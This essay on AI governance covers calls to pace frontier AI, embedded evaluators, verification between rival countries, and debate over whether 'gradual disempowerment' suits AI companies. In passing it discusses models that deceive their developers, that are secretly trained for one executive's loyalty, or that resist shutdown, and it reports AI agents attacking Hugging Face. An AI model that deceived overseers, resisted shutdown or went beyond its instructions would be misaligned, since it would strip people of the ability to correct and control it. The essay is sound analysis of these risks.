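In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for a pause. They argued that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Kulveit and Krueger give the same reason for expecting people to hand decisions to AI.

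Not all the signatories thought that pacing would work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred planning ahead to a panicked response during a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

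Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and argued that companies must slow down now. He was worried about the Hugging Face attack and about the fact that AI had begun to help build its own successors. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he estimated that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

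Slower development helps prevent takeover if researchers use the time well. It also gives legislators time to write rules on military AI before a coup becomes easy. Its effect on gradual disempowerment is less certain, because slowing the development of the best models doesn't stop firms from adopting existing ones. If people lose a tenth of their remaining influence each year, they lose 19% of it during a two-year delay. If they instead lose a fixed share with each new generation of AI, delaying the next generation delays the loss. Slower development would help more against gradual disempowerment if governments also limited how quickly AI could replace people in courts, ministries and armies.

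The effect of a slowdown also depends on what companies slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them could prevent some misuse, but it would also leave a few people with much more capable AI than anyone who might need to resist them, which is close to the situation Davidson fears in a coup.

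### Evaluators inside the companies

Pacing an industry requires a way to check that each company is keeping its commitments. Amodei proposes "embedded evaluators", outsiders with the same kind of access as employees. They would check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and assess the alignment of both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

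Access to training matters because a finished model may hide what it was trained to pursue. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for their models, but outsiders can't tell from those rules whether training followed them. An evaluator who can read the training data and question staff has some chance of finding a model that deceives its developers, which could lead to a takeover, or one secretly trained to be loyal to a single executive, which could enable a coup.

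Evaluation inside AI companies covers gradual disempowerment only if the evaluators ask different questions. They could check whose instructions the model follows when an institution and its users want different things, whether training rewards customers' reliance on the product, and whether the model is frank about harm its maker's products may do. These questions would take little extra work once the evaluators were inside the company, but the companies' commitments so far are about safety practices, incidents and alignment.

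The present arrangements also have practical weaknesses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings they cover. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

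OpenAI also dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Balesni also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak to third parties. Whoever is right about the dismissals, evaluators learn much less from frightened staff. A legal right to talk to evaluators would help more than another voluntary pledge.

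### Checking a rival country

Evaluators could also help with the problem Davidson raised, that rival countries won't let each other's AI inspect their own systems. An evaluator that neither country controlled could examine both countries' systems and report only whether each country had kept the agreement. Both governments would have to trust the evaluator, but that is easier than trusting each other.

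Neither government seems close to this. President Trump rejected the call to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei does want to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that it couldn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. He acknowledges that it would be hard to verify whether authoritarian states were complying, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

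Another obstacle, according to GideonF, is that the leaders of each AI-run organisation do best if everyone else switches off their AI first, because they can then outgrow the others before switching off their own. Inspectors help with this only if they can confirm that everyone is slowing down at the same time.

Some ways of guaranteeing an agreement would increase the danger they are meant to reduce. Davidson, arguing the proponents' side in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, noted that the strongest commitments between countries might require them to hand full control of their armies to AI. This could prevent a war, but people would have given up the power they would need most if the AI turned out to be misaligned. Inspections that people can end are less binding, but safer until there is much better evidence of alignment.

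### Where the measures conflict

A measure that reduces one risk can increase another. Greenblatt co-wrote a piece about paying AI systems to reveal that they are misaligned. Douglas told Roger that this makes sense in a single case, but he wondered what would happen if people did it often over the next few years. Catching one scheming model this way reduces the risk of takeover. But if payment becomes routine, AI systems will start to own money, and Roger's safeguard against strong AI rights will begin to fail without any change in the law. As a compromise, a human trustee could hold the payments, up to a limit, and spend them on purposes the AI chose.

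GideonF argues for being especially careful about granting AI systems legal rights. If the systems have a right not to be switched off, developers may build them to resist shutdown. Repealing the law later might then achieve nothing, because nobody would be able to switch them off.

Davidson also objects to requiring people to make every decision, because he thinks such a rule would do harm if the AI is well aligned. The paper asks for oversight only of critical decisions. The two sides could compromise by making these rules depend on evidence. A hospital might require a doctor to approve every AI prescription until independent studies showed that the approvals no longer prevented errors, and then require approval only for a sample. For soldiers and judges, the rule should last longer, because their power to refuse protects people even when an AI would make fewer mistakes.

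Strict oversight of AI can also help a government entrench itself. AI that always obeys the law would refuse a general's order to seize the capital, because the order would be illegal. But GideonF points out that a government could first write laws that keep it in power, and law-following AI would then enforce them. Officials who might have refused to do so would no longer be there. Rules for government AI therefore need limits that the current government can't change without approval from others, such as the courts and the opposition.

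The sharpest conflict is over how many organisations should build the most capable AI. If ten projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%. Merging them into a single project with the same 5% chance would cut the total risk to 5%, and the project could take its time because it had no rival. But whoever ran it would have AI that nobody else could match. An agreement among a few leading companies to pace their work creates a milder version of the same problem, since they would be setting limits for an industry they already dominate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is dangerous but thinks Amodei shouldn't be trusted with so much power over how to end it.

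## The worry that the idea suits AI companies and governments

People who don't trust AI companies to set their own limits may also wonder whether those companies would rather discuss gradual disempowerment than takeover. Gradual disempowerment could be a more comfortable topic because it happens slowly, through millions of decisions, and no one company causes it. A developer could express concern about it and keep building. A government could respond by commissioning a study, whereas a warning about takeover might have led it to limit training.

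*Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, by a co-author of the paper, compares AI to a button that pays $1,000,000 each time someone presses it but also warms the earth by a fraction of a degree. If 300 companies each press it once, and each press adds a hundredth of a degree, the earth warms by three degrees. Each company has caused only a three-hundredth of that warming, so every one of them can call for action on the climate and blame the others. A reader replied that if AI systems were pressing such buttons, people would call it a safety problem and try to take power away from those systems.

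### Who is worried

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, predicted in a forum comment that "gradual disempowerment" would "end up being (mis)used" as some of Christiano's writings were. He thinks those writings gave people, especially inside AI companies, intellectual cover for safety work that would never scale to much more powerful systems. He expects people who dislike the idea of AI takeover to adopt the term so that they can still count as part of the AI safety coalition when it suits them.

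Ngo's example is a Vox article about Christiano's scenarios, headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." Christiano had said little about robot armies, and Vox played them down further. Ngo suspects that both wanted to distance themselves from Yudkowsky's more dramatic scenarios. He adds that Sam Altman has justified racing to AGI by arguing that a slow takeoff is better than a fast one.

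This is a minority worry, and applying it to governments stretches Ngo's argument, which mostly concerned people in and around AI companies. In the same discussion, Jackson Wagner also worried that people who mainly want to talk about AI's present harms would take over the subject, since describing gradual disempowerment involves describing many small harms that already exist. Another commenter feared that political parties would then take sides on disempowerment, and that the party opposing it would be useless at preventing it.

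### Earlier safety arguments that helped AI companies

Ngo bases his fear on the past decade. In *What just happened?* he argues that researchers who wanted to make AI safe did a great deal to speed up its development, and justified each step on safety grounds.

One of his examples is WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project that let language models browse the internet. Its lead researcher argued that models that could look things up would be more honest, and several people who cared about alignment joined the work. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which drew many billions of dollars into the field.

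Another case is the "overhang" argument. If people have plenty of computing power but use it badly, a later discovery could make AI leap ahead, so it may be safer to make progress now and leave less room for a leap. Ngo complains that people applied this argument to whatever they already wanted to speed up, including algorithms, investment and public awareness. He includes himself in the criticism. When he reread an old post that questioned the community's attitude to AI companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

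Some of this history is disputed. Christiano has argued that training on human feedback, which he helped to develop, wasn't very important for ChatGPT. Ngo replies that human raters preferred a model trained with it to a model more than 100 times larger trained without it.

Even if Ngo is right about the history, the comparison with gradual disempowerment is loose, because the earlier arguments gave researchers a reason to build something and gradual disempowerment doesn't. A co-author of the paper told him that the idea was not "particularly convenient" for justifying routine work that helps an AI company. Ngo replied that it was still much more convenient than AI takeover.

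### Whether attention would move away from takeover

Ngo's worry counts against using the idea only if talk of gradual disempowerment draws attention away from takeover. He didn't claim that this had happened. He wrote that the people working on the subject were sincere and that most of them already believed in takeover risk.

Several of them hold both worries. The co-author who described the button thinks one of the most likely outcomes is that competition drives gradual disempowerment and a reckless race to superintelligence at the same time, until a rogue AI emerges. Mowshowitz also warns that things could go wrong earlier and faster, especially if developers fail to align a superintelligent system on the first attempt.

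But the same co-author reports that people often use the term in contrast with rogue AI, and that it resonates more with people outside AI safety circles. Takeover research loses nothing if those people would otherwise have ignored catastrophic risk, while Ngo has a point if they would have come to worry about takeover. Nobody has measured which is more common.

The funding figures show little sign of a shift. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes almost the opposite complaint, that talk of superintelligence has made democratic governance seem less urgent. It cites OpenAI's grants for research on aligning superhuman AI, $336 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy for safety research focused on alignment, and the UK's Alignment Project, which governments, companies and philanthropists jointly fund. The UK project also shows that a government can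 fund research instead of setting limits, whichever danger it has in mind.

The two concerns can still call for different technical work. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who tries to protect users' beliefs from distortion by giving a model better access to facts. This could also make the model more aware of its own situation, which would help it deceive its overseers. One reader, commenting on the list of ten ways, had come to judge every measure by whether it spreads or concentrates the power that comes from AI, and concluded that the theft of a model's weights isn't bad. For someone worried about takeover, stolen weights are close to the worst case, because nobody can then switch the model off. The reader admitted that most people on the forum disagree with him.

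### Whether fear of takeover produces limits

The worry also holds only if attention to takeover would have led to limits on developers. It sometimes has, as when OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But that pause was a response to a specific attack on an identifiable victim, and a slow loss of influence may never include such an event.

Fear of takeover has also not stopped people from building AI. Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026) reports Anthropic as saying that it considers AI potentially one of the most dangerous technologies ever, "yet we are developing this very technology ourselves". Anthropic reasons that powerful AI is coming anyway, so safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) adds that commercial success gives the company more influence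 over policy and industry norms. Ngo's own account fits this pattern, since most of the researchers he criticises worked for AI companies because they feared misaligned AI. A company that already treats a severe danger as a reason to build doesn't need a milder one as cover.

Governments have also turned away from catastrophic risk without help from the idea. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, less than a month after *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, the French hosts made safety one of five themes. Their lead organiser, Anne Bouverot, described the earlier focus on catastrophe as "a bit of a science fiction moment". US Vice President JD Vance opened his speech by saying he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. The summit's focus shifted from takeover mostly to economic opportunity.

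People can also use the language of disempowerment to argue for limits on AI development. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats scenarios where AI kills or disempowers people as a single reason to be able to slow development, and recommends "building the brakes" before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

### How developers have used the word

The best public example is an Anthropic study of Claude conversations, in which Sharma and colleagues use the narrower term "situational disempowerment" for distortions of a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

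They connect this to the larger argument by saying that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams win work because they are faster, but their output reflects human values less well, the economy and culture could drift away from those values even while people are still employed. Sharma and colleagues call the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured.

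Anthropic's summary for general readers leaves this connection out. It mentions neither gradual disempowerment nor takeover, and says only that concerns about AI undermining human agency are common in theoretical discussions of risk. It describes the harm as happening in particular conversations, where people are "voluntarily ceding" their autonomy and Claude obliges. It proposes safeguards that follow a user over time, more research and better user education. These might help a person who lets Claude write her messages to her husband, but they would do nothing about a ministry that replaces its clerks with Claude.

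Ngo predicted roughly this use of a serious word for a manageable problem. But the summary is more candid than a company looking for cover would need to be, since it includes unflattering findings about Anthropic's product and reports that the problem seems to be growing. Anthropic also repeated its more alarming language in the constitution it published the same month as the study.

The term is also losing precision without companies' influence. In a list of ten ways to think about the idea, the co-author writes that many people now take gradual disempowerment to be mostly about losing skills such as critical thinking. The co-author doesn't fully accept this concern or see how it leads to total disempowerment. A company can respond to a worry about lost skills by adding a tutoring feature.

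Anthropic's publications can't show how the whole industry behaves. A better test would be to follow several developers' system cards, safety policies and grants over a few years and record which dangers delayed a release. If developers wrote more about disempowerment while the delays stopped, Ngo's case would be much stronger.

### Reasons to avoid the subject

Kulveit thinks the incentives mostly discourage taking the idea seriously. In his post on shell games and flinches, he told researchers at leading AI companies that engaging deeply with the argument was probably "not in your institution's self-interest". He said these companies grew out of worries about power and the technical dangers of AGI, not about the economy. Their plans for success rely on influence over the technology, and he thought it unclear whether that influence would help much if people lost power through markets and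 governments.

Kulveit's example is Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes in some detail how AI could transform biology, perhaps preventing Alzheimer's disease. But about the point when the present economy "will no longer make sense", Amodei says only that society will need a broader conversation about how to organise the economy. Kulveit was glad that Amodei raised the issue at all, but thought companies found it hard to ask where the whole enterprise leads even if everything works as intended.

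He sees similar pressures among researchers outside the companies, where it is hard to persuade funders to support a project that spans economics, politics and culture. In reply to Ngo, a co-author described a "funny coalition" of people who would rather not think about gradual disempowerment. Some fear that it distracts from the prospect of dying very soon, some think it distracts from helping the good company to win, and others would like AI safety to be a set of neat technical puzzles.

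*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that institutions focus on visible crises over invisible structural risks, and that this habit itself removes people from decisions. The paper is set around 2049, so it is more an argument about incentives than evidence about present governments. If Sahoo is right, officials are more likely to ignore gradual disempowerment than to use it as an excuse.

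A company can also welcome human disempowerment openly. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit attacked a blog post by Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work. He read the post as advocating faster disempowerment on the grounds that technology follows a fixed course, and said its moral argument sounded like "misleading PR" and denied people any agency. *Why do we need social singularity?* makes a milder version of this charge against Kulveit himself and his co-authors. It criticises them for writing of "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives" and for showing feedback that only makes things worse, as if workers, voters and politicians would never resist. It compares a new technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through, an image borrowed from the historian Alex Roland.

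That criticism applies to the part of the argument most open to abuse, because a developer can excuse its own decisions by telling a story in which nobody decides anything. Kulveit and colleagues would reject that use, since they propose limits that governments could choose to adopt.

### What each danger would require of a company

The two charges concern different versions of the idea, so they are compatible even though they seem to contradict each other. The table compares what a developer would have to do to act on each danger.

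| | Acting on takeover | Acting on gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test whether the model deceives people or resists correction | Estimate whose work and decisions it will replace |
| In use | Watch for agents that go beyond their instructions | Check that customers can still overrule the model and manage without it |
| Sign of failure | An incident, often with a date and a victim | A decline that appears only over years |
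| Main cost | Delay, staff and perhaps some capability | Revenue from replacing people |

A company that has made its AI safe from takeover can sell as much of it as it likes. Acting on gradual disempowerment would mean selling less of a product that works, or supporting laws that make rivals sell less too, so Kulveit is right that the full argument is unwelcome to developers. But nobody has agreed how much replacement of humans is too much, so a company can claim to take the danger seriously without breaking any commitment, and Ngo is right that this vaguer version of the idea suits developers.

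Ngo proposed using the term only for the specific scenario, not as a banner for a movement. He describes his own research with phrases such as "understanding power", and suggested a field devoted to empowering humans, which could also address takeover. The co-author answered that he and his colleagues already call their wider subject "post-AGI civilizational equilibria", though the catchier name would have been easier to promote. He also objected that a field of study can't replace the name of a danger. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested replacing "gradual" with "inexorable", which might discourage officials from assuming they have decades.

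Changing the name would do less than setting a threshold. For example, if a developer promised not to sell a system for deciding benefit claims unless the agency kept enough staff to take over the work within a month, outsiders could check whether the developer had kept its promise.

### Convenience and truth

Suiting AI companies doesn't make an idea true or false. A tobacco company that funded research into air pollution would have had an obvious motive, but the pollution would still have been harmful. A company's motive matters only when people treat its opinion as evidence.

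This applies equally to the sceptics' reply that aligned AI will solve the problem. That answer suits developers well, since it implies they should finish the product they already want to build. If a company would give it 95% of the time when it was true and 90% of the time when it was false, someone who started with even odds should move only to about 51% after hearing it from the company.

Greenblatt and Davidson don't work for companies that sell AI, however, and both have publicly explained why they came to rely on aligned AI. Pointing out that the conclusion is convenient for OpenAI doesn't answer their arguments. It is a better reason to press OpenAI, or any developer that gives the same reply, on who would receive the AI's help and what would happen if the AI advised selling less AI.
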